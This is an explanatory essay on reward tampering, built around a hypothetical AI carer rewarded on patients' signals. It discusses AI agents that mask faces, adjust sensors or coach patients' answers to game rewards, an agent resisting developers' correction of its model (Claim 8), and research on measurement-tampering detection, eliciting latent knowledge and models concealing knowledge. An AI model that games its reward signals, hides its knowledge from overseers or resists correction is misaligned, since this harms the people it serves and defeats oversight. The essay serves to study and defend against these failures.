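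An agent's model may also change for good reasons, such as further training, and the new model may encode the same belief differently. For example, the old model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and the new model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that uses the first number would then encourage opposite behaviour before and after the change. The agent's goals would shift even though nothing in the world had changed, a problem known as time-inconsistency.

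An agent that takes this into account will foresee that its successor may pursue something else. Its present action can affect the future model, and through it the future action, the resulting belief and the reward. The paper's Claim 8 is that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. For example, if developers wanted to correct the carer's mistaken view that a drug relieves pain, the carer might resist, because its present model predicts that the corrected version would treat patients worse. Or it could accept the new model but adjust the reward function to match.

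Claim 9 concerns an agent that ignores such changes to its model. It plans as though its current model would choose all its later actions, and as though future models carried no information about the state of the world. No path leads from its action through the future model to its reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal to influence that model. This removes any reason to resist the developers' correction, but also any reason to protect the model from accidental damage.

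Both claims concern the predictive model, not the camera or the face. Everitt and colleagues conclude from Claim 9 that belief-based rewards solve input tampering, provided that the reward function can determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task.

### The assumptions

The protection against masking and the two claims about the model rest on the following assumptions.

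1. The reward is linear in the agent's probabilities. The scores themselves can take any form, so a designer may count severe pain a hundred times as heavily as mild pain.
2. The agent is coherent. It predicts signals and updates its belief with one model, following the rules of probability.
3. The belief takes into account what the agent did and all its uncertainty about the effects. Hibbard's own design falls short here, because it uses the single most probable model. If a carer were 60% sure that a drug relieved pain and 40% sure that it only relaxed the face, this design would score the drug as though relief were certain.
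4. The agent plans with that model and does not simply repeat whatever earned belief-based reward in the past.
5. The model is correct about how actions affect the person and how the person's state shows. An agent with a coherent but mistaken model still expects no gain from altering signals alone, but it may sincerely choose a treatment that does not work.
6. The welfare standard is right, and the agent cannot change it. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, treats corruption of the source of an agent's values as a separate problem from self-delusion. He proposes a further change to the utility function, which would judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another.
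7. The reward function stays fixed and interprets belief states correctly. Otherwise the agent could seek out beliefs that the function misreads. Everitt and colleagues argue that a stable model makes its belief states interpretable in principle.
8. The model and its beliefs are private, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's actions. If nurses read the carer's belief from a screen and adjust the patient's care, this assumption fails.
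9. Observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. Training a model to predict observations gives it a reason to represent suffering only if the suffering would eventually make some observation different. In the gridworld, the agent sees the real diamonds before any tampering and can clear away the fake ones later.
10. The world fits the formal framework, with separate time steps and well-defined channels for actions and observations.

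Hibbard also proves that an agent that can rewrite itself will not change its utility function if it discounts the future at a constant rate, changes itself only for a strict improvement, and runs a program that the environment cannot read or alter.

Researchers have tested whether language models satisfy the coherence assumption. A coherent agent cannot predict which way its belief will move, because its current belief already includes whatever it can foresee. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If an agent's beliefs lack this property, the agent may be able to raise its expected belief without changing anything in the world.

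He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for such failures in six models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model rated how strongly the reasoning expressed a belief at each stage, and the researchers measured the slope relating the initial belief to the later change in belief. The slope should be zero for a coherent reasoner, but it was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. A carer with this habit that began fairly confident its patient was well could expect to become more confident just by thinking for longer, and it would receive more belief-based reward for doing so.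 The study measured the beliefs that the models expressed, which need not match the probabilities that a planning system would use.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable pattern by reading the probabilities directly. They had Llama 3.1, a small open model, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Supplying a few ordinary answers in advance suppressed most of the drift, and fine-tuning against drift reduced it without lowering accuracy. A steady average is necessary for coherence but does not prove it, and it does not make a belief correct, since a model could settle firmly on the view that a masked patient is well.

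### When the reward is not linear in the belief

Suppose a hospital decides not to reward weak beliefs in the patient's recovery. The carer now receives a reward of 1 if its belief that the patient is well is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. With the ordinary face as its signal, Treat leads to a belief of 0.955 with probability 0.66 and 0.206 with probability 0.34. Only the first belief reaches 0.8, so the expected reward for Treat is 0.66.

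Suppose the carer can also adjust the signal, and makes it read "well" whenever the patient is well and 58.3% of the time when the patient is still suffering. The signal then reads "well" with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.583 = 0.875. Given that reading, the probability that the patient is well is 0.7/0.875 = 0.8, which just meets the threshold. The carer's average reward is therefore 0.875, although the treatment works no better than before.

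In this case the carer has not deceived itself, because it knows exactly how it altered the signal and its beliefs are correct. Those beliefs still average 0.7 (0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0). But under the bar, the carer gets the same reward for a belief of 0.8 as for one of 0.955, and nothing for 0.206, so it gains by holding a belief of just 0.8 in more cases. This may harm patients. When treatment fails, the ordinary face shows distress nine times out of ten, whereas the adjusted signal reveals the suffering only five times out of twelve. The carer would even prefer a treatment that worked 53% of the time, combined with a suitably adjusted signal, to Treat with an ordinary face, because 0.53/0.8 is slightly more than 0.66.

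Economists know this problem from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both start out believing guilt is 30% likely. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report its result honestly. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction 30% of the time. But the prosecutor can choose one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, even knowing why the prosecutor chose that investigation.

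The rules of probability require the judge's possible later beliefs to average 30%, the initial belief, a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. They prove that this is the only restriction, so for any set of later beliefs with that average, some investigation produces it. The prosecutor can therefore choose whichever of these sets leads to the most convictions.

The carer is both prosecutor and judge, since it arranges the evidence and earns reward for the resulting belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow note a strong connection between their model and work on people who have preferences about their own beliefs and choose what information to obtain. In their model, the sender cannot distort or hide a result after seeing it. Under the same rule, the carer sets up the signal before reading it and cannot forget an unwelcome reading.

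To find the best signal, they plot the reward against the belief, then draw the lowest curve that lies on or above the plot and never bends upwards. The curve's height at the starting belief is the most that any signal can earn. For the carer, the plot is flat at 0 until it jumps to 1 at a belief of 0.8. The curve therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.8, then stays flat. At the starting belief of 0.7, its height is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, so no other signal could earn more.

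The shape of the reward therefore determines how much information the agent prefers to get from its sensors. If the reward is concave in the belief (bending downwards), no information is best, and if it is convex, full information is best. If it is linear, every signal gives the same expected reward. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, in *bayesian persuasion*, applied the model to the danger of AI systems that persuade people, but expected that defining the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. The best signal is easy to find in the carer example because there are only two states.

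Some ordinary engineering choices make rewards nonlinear. For instance, a designer might have the system score only the most probable state, which amounts to a threshold at 0.5. In the table below, the carer uses Treat each time and only the signal differs.

| Signal after Treat | Linear reward | Bar at 0.8 | Most probable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary face | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
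| Adjusted as above | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| None | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, the carer does best by covering the camera. Without a signal, its belief that the person is well stays at 0.7, so "well" remains the most probable state and the carer earns full reward every time, including the 30% of cases in which the person is still in pain.

A stricter bar reduces the gain from blurring the signal. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a reward function could encourage an agent to reveal the state of its task by rewarding it only when it has clearly completed the task. With a bar at 0.95, the best adjusted signal earns 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, still more than the 0.70 from a perfect one. The advantage disappears only if the carer must be certain. But the ordinary face never raises the belief above 0.955, so the carer would then earn nothing without better evidence, and would have a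 reason to keep examining the patient even if the examinations hurt.

Other designs deliberately reward certainty. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) develops a planning method for information-gathering problems in which the reward can be any function of the belief. Rewarding certainty suits an agent whose job is to find something out, but the carer's job is to relieve pain. Suppose its designers add a bonus equal to the sum of the squared probabilities of the two states, which is 1 when the carer is certain and 0.5 when it considers both states equally likely. Treat with an ordinary face earns an average bonus of about 0.83. Mask earns 1, because the carer is certain that the person is still suffering. If the designers weighted the bonus at more than about 4.2 times the welfare score, the carer would earn more by leaving the person in pain than by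 trying a treatment that might fail.

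## How welfare is estimated from signals and where the estimate fails

The carer gains nothing by masking a face when its reward is linear in its own correct belief about whether the person is suffering. But a trained model does not explicitly output the probability that someone is suffering. Designers have to train either a separate estimator that infers this probability from the signals or a reporter that extracts it from the agent's model. Training normally requires examples labelled with the right answer, and nobody has observed the right answer about welfare.

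### What the signals leave undecided

Suppose 66% of a ward's patients look calm after treatment. Let p be the share who are well, a the chance that a well patient looks calm, and b the chance that a suffering one does. Then

p × a + (1 − p) × b = 0.66.

In the carer's original numbers, 70% of patients are well, and a calm face is seen on 90% of well patients and 10% of those in pain, so 66% of all patients look calm (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). The total would also be 66% if only 20% of patients were well and 60% of those in pain kept a calm face (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6). Data from another thousand patients would make the 66% more precise but would not help show which account is correct.

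Adding more kinds of signal can help distinguish groups of patients. With three signals that are independent of one another given the patient's state, a statistician can usually recover two groups and the signals each tends to show. The data still don't show which group is well, because swapping the labels "well" and "unwell" would leave every prediction unchanged, so someone has to assume that calm patients tend to be comfortable.

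Watching what people choose leaves a similar gap. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly picks among several options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the picks. The user may misread results, registering a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ then feels like one that succeeds with probability

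u × μ + v × (1 − μ).

A user who misperceives outcomes makes picks with exactly the same probabilities as a user who perceives them accurately and whose options really succeed at the rates the first user perceives. No method that uses only the picks can tell the two users apart better than guessing, however many picks are recorded. For example, a patient who mistakes half of all failed doses for successes will make the same choices about a painkiller that works 40% of the time as a patient with accurate perception would make about one that works 70% of the time.

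Biechy and colleagues also prove that intervening can help identify misreading caused by confirmation bias, where the user discounts failures more heavily the more they already trust the option. If the observer makes the option fail many times in a row, an accurate user gives up on it while a biased user keeps choosing it. The proof does not cover misreading at a fixed rate, and on a ward the test would mean deliberately withholding relief.

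### Anchoring the estimate

Recommender systems usually score posts by a weighted sum of clicks, replies and other engagement. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) worked out what a designer must add to these signals to estimate value. Their method represents whether the user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no variable V, and scores the item by the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did. They tried it on millions of Twitter users.

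A Bayesian network connects the observed behaviours to V, the hidden variable for whether the user values an item. The network is built like a causal influence diagram without decision or utility nodes, and it can express, for instance, that people must open a post before they can reply to it. The designer chooses one behaviour as the anchor, A, and assumes a value for P(V = 1 | A = 1). On Twitter the anchor was a click on "See less often", and the assumed probability was 0, meaning that nobody who values a notification ever clicks "See less often" on it.

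An anchor must meet three further conditions. A call button that patients press when they hurt would be a natural anchor for the carer, but it could fail each of them.

1. Whatever else the person has done, the hidden state must change the chance of the anchor. The button fails for patients who can't move their hands.
2. The anchor must not influence the other signals. The button fails if pressing it brings a nurse whose company relaxes the patient's face.
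3. Once the person has given the anchor feedback, the earlier behaviours that led to it must add no information about the hidden state. The button fails if a press from a patient who has complained all day is weaker evidence of pain than a press from a quiet one.

The general proof solves two linear equations for each pattern of behaviour b. When the anchor never occurs alongside V = 1, as Milli and colleagues assumed for Twitter, the solution reduces to a single division:

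P(V = 0 | b) = P(A = 1 | b) / P(A = 1 | b, V = 0).

Suppose comfortable patients (V = 1) on the ward never press the button and suffering patients press it 20% of the time. If 1% of calm-faced patients press it, then 0.01/0.20, or 5%, of calm-faced patients are suffering.

The ward can count the 1% of patients who press, but it can't check that 20% of suffering patients press without already knowing who is suffering. If only 10% of them press, the true share of suffering patients is 10%, twice the estimate. Milli and colleagues face a similar problem and make more assumptions to address it. They set the overall share of valued notifications at 0.5, arguing that this number only rescales the scores. This is enough for ranking posts, but a hospital estimating how many patients are in pain would need the right number. Milli and colleagues also compare notifications sent at random with notifications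 chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They further assume that people who value a notification behave the same way in both sets of data.

Milli and colleagues call this last step heuristic and caution that if the older algorithm was optimised for clicks, people may click more on the items it chose for reasons unrelated to value. The calibration is therefore least reliable where an earlier system has already learned to increase the signal.

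The researchers fitted three versions of the network to three days of Twitter data. The simplest treated all behaviours as independent given V, whether the user values the item. It produced so many impossible negative probabilities that correcting them left nearly every behaviour with a value of 0. The second included the steps that the app requires, such as opening a notification before replying. It gave a clicked notification only a 0.316 chance of being valued, below the starting 0.5, because people often open a notification to see what it is before clicking "See less often", the anchor. The third added arrows from clicking and opening to the anchor, which raised the figure for a click to 0.652. In this version, a reply indicated a 0.932 chance of value, and lingering for more than twelve seconds indicated a 0.948 chance.

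The anchor and the data were the same in all three versions. Whether a click counted for or against value depended on two arrows that the designers drew, and they chose the final version partly because its results looked reasonable. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this checks only the measure's internal structure. They list four other kinds of evidence that a measure would need:

- whether the available behaviours can capture value at all;
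- whether people behave as they do for the assumed reasons;
- whether the scores agree with outside measures such as surveys;
- what happens when a system optimises for the scores.

The second check rules out using favourites on tweets as the anchor. People may favourite a tweet because they value it, but they also do it to bookmark the tweet or to end a conversation.

The last item matters most for the carer, because an agent rewarded on the estimate can also act on the anchor. If the carer masks every patient but leaves the button alone, 20% of the calm-faced patients press it, and refitting the model shows that all of them are suffering. If the carer also moves the button so that only 2% press it, the same formula gives an estimate of 10% suffering. Milli and colleagues recommend refitting the model regularly as behaviour changes, presuming that the anchor stays stable.

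### Waiting for later outcomes

Asking people weeks later how they are doing is one way to anchor the estimate to something harder to tamper with. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in version of their language models that is optimised for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. They propose measuring regret, progress towards goals and responses to validated psychological questionnaires. Even without tampering, a calm face can mislead about well-being in this sense, since pain and happiness can occur together. A woman in labour, for example, may be in great pain and very happy.

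In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues found a case in which an immediate behavioural sign did not match a later measure of well-being. They recruited 2,302 people from a representative UK sample for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% had followed it. But the advice temporarily lowered well-being right after the conversation, and there was no lasting difference in well-being between the two groups.

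A designer who took "the user followed the advice" as a sign of benefit would therefore have overrated the advice sessions. People do filter advice to some extent. *Tailored to you* (Ungless, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly. But advice that does no good can still come with persuasive reasons. The trial is a limited test of AI advice in general because it covered a single session, relied on self-reports and had no group without a chatbot, so both conversations may have helped or harmed equally. In one comparison, following advice and well-being did rise together. When the model had access to personal details, people followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported higher well-being at follow-up than people whose advice was not personalised.

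Other studies also indicate that the timing of the measurement matters. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot raised people's well-being in the moment more than journaling did, but did not establish whether the gain lasts. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Purpose-built tools may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, reports preliminary benefits from a chatbot designed around users' strengths, but also leaves open whether they last.

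Delayed measures are also imperfect anchors because people drop out. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants over a few weeks, but only 439 of the 1,182 Character.AI users (37.1%) answered the second survey a year later. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, which needs assumptions about the people who left. If the least happy users leave, an uncorrected average rises without anyone feeling better, and an agent rewarded on that average would gain by driving them away.

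Delay also makes it harder to tell which action caused the outcome, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Suppose the ward sends a questionnaire a week later, after the mask has worn off, and it classifies both well and suffering patients correctly 90% of the time. If nothing else has changed, the expected reward is 0.66 for Treat and 0.10 for Mask. If 60% of the patients who were still suffering recover on their own during the week, the expected rewards become 0.804 and 0.58, and the ward would need about eight times as many patients to tell the two actions apart with the same confidence. Anderson and colleagues warn that training tends to drift towards whatever signal is plentiful, which is why companies use immediate approval.

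The questionnaire is still an observed signal, so the delay doesn't help if the carer can mask again on the day it arrives or influence how patients fill it in.

### An estimator that ignores the action

Suppose the ward has solved the calibration problem. Its estimator knows exactly how ordinary patients look: 90% of well patients and 10% of suffering ones appear calm. It starts from even odds for every patient and updates on the face, but nobody tells it what the carer did. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being well given a calm face is

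(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and the probability given a distressed face is 0.1. An action's expected reward is therefore 0.9 times the chance of a calm face plus 0.1 times the chance of a distressed one:

- Treat: 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.628
- Blunt: 0.884 × 0.9 + 0.116 × 0.1 = 0.807
- Mask: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The designers' inferred-state reward uses correct numbers for ordinary patients, but it ranks the three actions in the same order as the reward for a calm face, so the agent masks again. Scoring a chatbot's replies by the emotion that another program infers from the user's words has the same structure.

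Changing the prior doesn't stop the reward from favouring the action most likely to produce a calm face. When the only possible signals are a calm face and a distressed one, the expected reward is the score for a distressed face plus a fixed bonus times the probability of a calm one. The bonus is positive as long as a calm face is evidence that the person is well, so a higher probability of a calm face means a higher expected reward.

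General suspicion of the carer doesn't help much either. Suppose the estimator assigns a probability s that the carer masked any given patient, and starts from even odds only for the others. Scores fall as s rises, but their order stays the same until s reaches about 89%. Above that, a calm face becomes evidence of suffering, and the carer would gain by making its patients look distressed.

A second sensor can change the order. Suppose the estimator also reads the patient's pulse, which Mask does not affect. The table shows the expected reward when the pulse reading is correct 80% or 90% of the time, whichever state the patient is in.

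| Action | Chance that suffering ends | Face only | Face and 80% pulse | Face and 90% pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.7 | 0.628 | 0.640 | 0.656 |
| Blunt | 0.98 | 0.807 | 0.836 | 0.875 |
| Mask | 0 | 0.86 | 0.715 | 0.524 |

Even the weaker pulse sensor stops the carer from masking, but the carer then blunts instead. Blunting is the correct choice under a standard that counts only the absence of suffering, so better sensors can't remove the objection to it. The sensors also stop preventing masking once the carer finds a drug that both relaxes the face and steadies the pulse. If the drug makes both signs look normal 95% of the time, masking earns about 0.94 even with the better sensor.

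Telling the estimator which action the carer took would lower Mask's score to 0, provided the estimator knows what Mask does. The designers can supply that knowledge for a familiar drug. But a capable carer may use a new combination of drugs whose effects are represented only in its own model, and then the designers need to extract the information from that model.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

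Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, named this problem and illustrated it with a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's locks and traps. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. To predict that the video will look normal after the theft, the predictor must somehow represent the trick.

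The obvious remedy is to ask. Designers attach a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They use scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in scenes that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

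- The direct translator takes what the predictor represents about the world and converts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

People's conclusions about the training scenes are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ only when a trick is too sophisticated for people to notice. If the human labellers make even a few mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

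For the carer, a direct translator would give Mask a score of 0. A human simulator that copied a nurse who saw only the face and began with even odds would give it 0.86, the same as the faulty estimator. The reporter turns the agent's own belief into a reward, so rewarding that belief depends on the reporter being a direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues test each idea by looking for a single conceivable case in which it fails. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scenes. The operator knows which of a hundred software weaknesses they exploited, while an observer might check three others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer would then give wrong answers in training, and a direct translator would do better.

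The counterexample is a reporter that reasons in human terms but much more thoroughly than any observer. It checks all hundred weaknesses, finds the one the operator used, and answers every training question as well as the direct translator does. Later the AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. Reasoning in human terms, however careful, will not reveal that fact, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

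The next two proposals expand human understanding. The first uses AI assistants to help people do science, but Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary training might learn some things far more easily than science can explain them. The second has people adopt the most predictive model that training can find, and they reply that this model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. Their counterexamples show that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is in a real system.

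In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the problem, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* describes one group of proposals that compared two worlds with identical videos, one with the diamond and one without. A human simulator answers from the video, so it gives the same answer in both worlds, and the proposals rewarded reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter can earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video. Its answers then vary between the worlds without depending on whether the diamond is there.

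The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a different approach, which is to find the normal reason why the predictor predicts a visible diamond, using cases without tampering, and then check whether the same reason applies in a new case. Normally the diamond appears because light bounces off a stable object, but after a swap it appears because a thief built a convincing copy. For the carer, the normal reason for a calm face would be that the person is not suffering. Mask would fail the check, and Blunt would pass it. The plan needs a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations inside a large model. The centre had no adequate version of either and thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible.

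### Tests on language models

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a task that researchers can score. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short computer program in which a list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and a "robber" and a "protector" each run some code. Three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock of equal hardness, while the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and prints the description. Another dataset contains stories about an AI system that must make a profit and sometimes forges a bank's website to fool the auditor.

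Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted part, where some measurements are wrong and the training data don't label which. A hospital has roughly this kind of data if its staff fully understand some treatments but not others. The task is to turn a language model that predicts the measurements into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones.

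One method uses disagreement among the measurements. If the vault looks shiny but not hard, something has gone wrong. Roger and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise such cases, then applied it to cases where every measurement looked good. This could work for the carer if some attempts at masking relax the face but leave the pulse racing. The classifier has less to learn from if every attempt succeeds or leaves no trace. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but did worse than a detector trained on the true answers. The simple alternatives did better on the dataset about whether computer code is correct, which is the closest to a task engineers already face. The researchers also built the tampering into the examples by hand, so the results don't show how well the methods would catch a model that had learned to tamper.

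Later work shows fairly clearly that models often contain correct information that their answers leave out. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews several such findings, including experiments where simple classifiers recovered the right answer from a model's internal activity when its output was wrong. Its own method trains a second personality within the model to report what the first leaves out. *MechELK* (2026) combines several techniques for locating and checking internal representations. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

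In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Many of the techniques they tested helped an auditor guess the secret. The most effective ones supplied the opening words of a response and let the model continue.

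The researchers in these experiments knew the right answer, so they could check whether a method had found it. Ward staff could do the same with drugs whose effects they understand. They could not check the answer for a new drug that causes every available sensor to give a false reading, and a human simulator would pass every check they could run.

To address this gap more directly, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on judgements made with different amounts of oversight, each labelled with its level. It then asks the model to judge as an ideal evaluator would, at a level of oversight that never occurred in training. The model is meant to use its own knowledge to fill in the missing level. But it could instead extrapolate from careless and careful human judges to an extremely careful human judge, which is the reporter in Christiano and colleagues' counterexample.

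### When "welfare" matches nothing in the agent's model

A direct translator needs something to translate, and John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this may be missing. People care about things like trees, friends and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. These things are variables in people's models of the world, but people want them to be real, not just to believe in them. Someone who cares about a stranger's happiness wants the stranger to be happy, even if they never find out.

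Wentworth's clearest example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI system trying to help can't find out whether the ghosts are happy, because its model contains no ghosts. Adopting the person's model would make its predictions worse, but the thing the person cares about is undefined in its own model. A concept like "tree" is different because it describes a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with predictions, so even a very different kind of mind would probably notice it. The problem is to determine which human variables correspond to something in another model, and what they correspond to.

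The concept of suffering may only partly match anything in an accurate model of a patient. In the running example, W is a single variable that is either 0 or 1, but a carer with a detailed model of the body might instead track nerve signals, stress hormones, attention and memory. Usually these change together, so any of them could serve as a measure of suffering. But suppose a patient groans through a procedure under a sedative that prevents memories from forming, and afterwards says that it was fine. The carer's model might correctly predict every groan, hormone level and later remark without determining whether W was 0 or 1, and people might disagree about it too.

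The difficulty remains even if people approve the carer's actions directly, so that nobody has to define W. Wentworth points out that this works only if people can predict what the actions will do and have the concepts to understand them. A premodern doctor could not have judged a proposed change to a patient's genes without the concept of a gene.

A capable language model may well already understand what people mean by "suffering", as people often argue, and that would help a designer locate the right variable. The designer must still make the reward depend on that variable. If a model that understands the word perfectly is trained on a nurse's ratings, its reward depends on what the nurse believes.

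## Learning from people what counts as good for them

Even a carer who knew a patient's state perfectly would not know whether Blunt is a success. Some patients would accept numbness in exchange for relief, and others would rather keep some pain than lose the capacity to feel. These patients can be in the same state W and differ only in θ, the welfare standard.

Suppose a patient may hold either of two standards. The relief standard gives 1 if the suffering ends and 0 otherwise. The feeling standard gives 1 only if the suffering ends and the person can still feel. Treat scores 0.70 under both. Blunt scores 0.98 under the relief standard and 0 under the feeling standard. If the carer considers the two equally likely, Blunt averages 0.49, so the carer chooses Treat. If it could find out each patient's standard first, it would use Blunt for half its patients and Treat for the other half, and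 average 0.84.

### The standard as a hidden fact

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of learning as a game between a person and a robot. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's actions and infers what reward they are pursuing. In the cooperative version, both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, which changes as they act, and aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot. The parameter θ, which sets the standard for what is rewarded, is drawn once before play, and only the human sees it. The robot aims to satisfy the person's desires rather than adopt them as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, its goal is for that person to have coffee.

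The robot never observes its reward during the game, so it must act on its belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and this belief. Everitt and colleagues call such agents direct learning agents. Whatever people say or do is evidence about θ, but the reward depends on θ itself.

The alternative is to adopt whatever standard the person states. The difference becomes clear when the carer can influence the answer. Suppose an open question always gets a true answer, but the carer can also coach patients by praising sedation until they all endorse the relief standard. A direct learner that understands coaching learns nothing from a coached answer.

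| What the carer does first | Expected reward, direct learning | Expected reward, answer adopted as the standard | Average score by patients' real standards, answer adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Asks an open question | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Coaches the answer | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

A carer that adopts the answer will coach every patient and then blunt every patient. The direct learner asks an open question.

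### Why only informative answers help

Let D be the data that people provide. In the diagram for direct learning, θ has arrows to D and to the reward, and the agent's action also has an arrow to D. No arrow runs from the action to θ. The data reach the reward by only one route:

action → D → later action → state → reward.

This route runs through one of the agent's later actions, so the agent can gain from influencing the data D only by making them more informative. The data carry information only about θ. It follows that the only instrumental goal a direct learner can have for the data is to make them more informative about the intended standard (Claim 4 in the reward-tampering paper).

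The carer example shows the same thing. If the carer assigns probability p to the patient holding the relief standard, its best available score is the larger of 0.70 and 0.98p. This is convex in p, so more information cannot lower the score on average. An open question moves p from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, while coaching leaves it at 0.5.

Claim 4 rests on three assumptions, and each can fail on a ward.

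1. The data are private to the agent, as its beliefs had to be under belief-based rewards. This fails if a patient's answer leads nurses to change a dose. The carer then has a reason to push for whichever answer leads to the dose it prefers.
2. The data carry no information about how the world will change. This fails if patients who dread numbness also spit out their sedatives. The answer then helps to predict whether a pill will be swallowed, and the carer may choose questions for that purpose.
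3. The reward does not depend on the data. This fails if the hospital adds a bonus whenever a patient reports being satisfied with the decision.

The third failure is common because feedback is often the reward itself, as clicks are for the content recommender. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that using an assistant to help the person judge makes manipulation harder, but leaves the person's preferences on the causal path to the reward.

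Claim 4 also requires that there be no arrow from the action to θ. A real carer may be able to change what its patient wants, in which case this condition fails. Later work on assistance games has relaxed other restrictions. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends the games to language-model assistants whose users have open-ended, evolving preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences differ from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before play begins.

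### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general test for whether an agent that learns its standard while acting on it can steer what it learns. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions R, given the full history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come from beliefs about which environment μ the agent is in:

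P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The environment determines the right reward function, and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it faces. A weaker property, unriggability, requires that the agent's choice of policy not change the average reward function it expects to learn.

Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker pays 10 by the banker's standard, and being a doctor pays 1 by the doctor's. What kind of learning this is depends on what the child believes about the parents:

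- If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks the career by picking the parent, and asks the mother.
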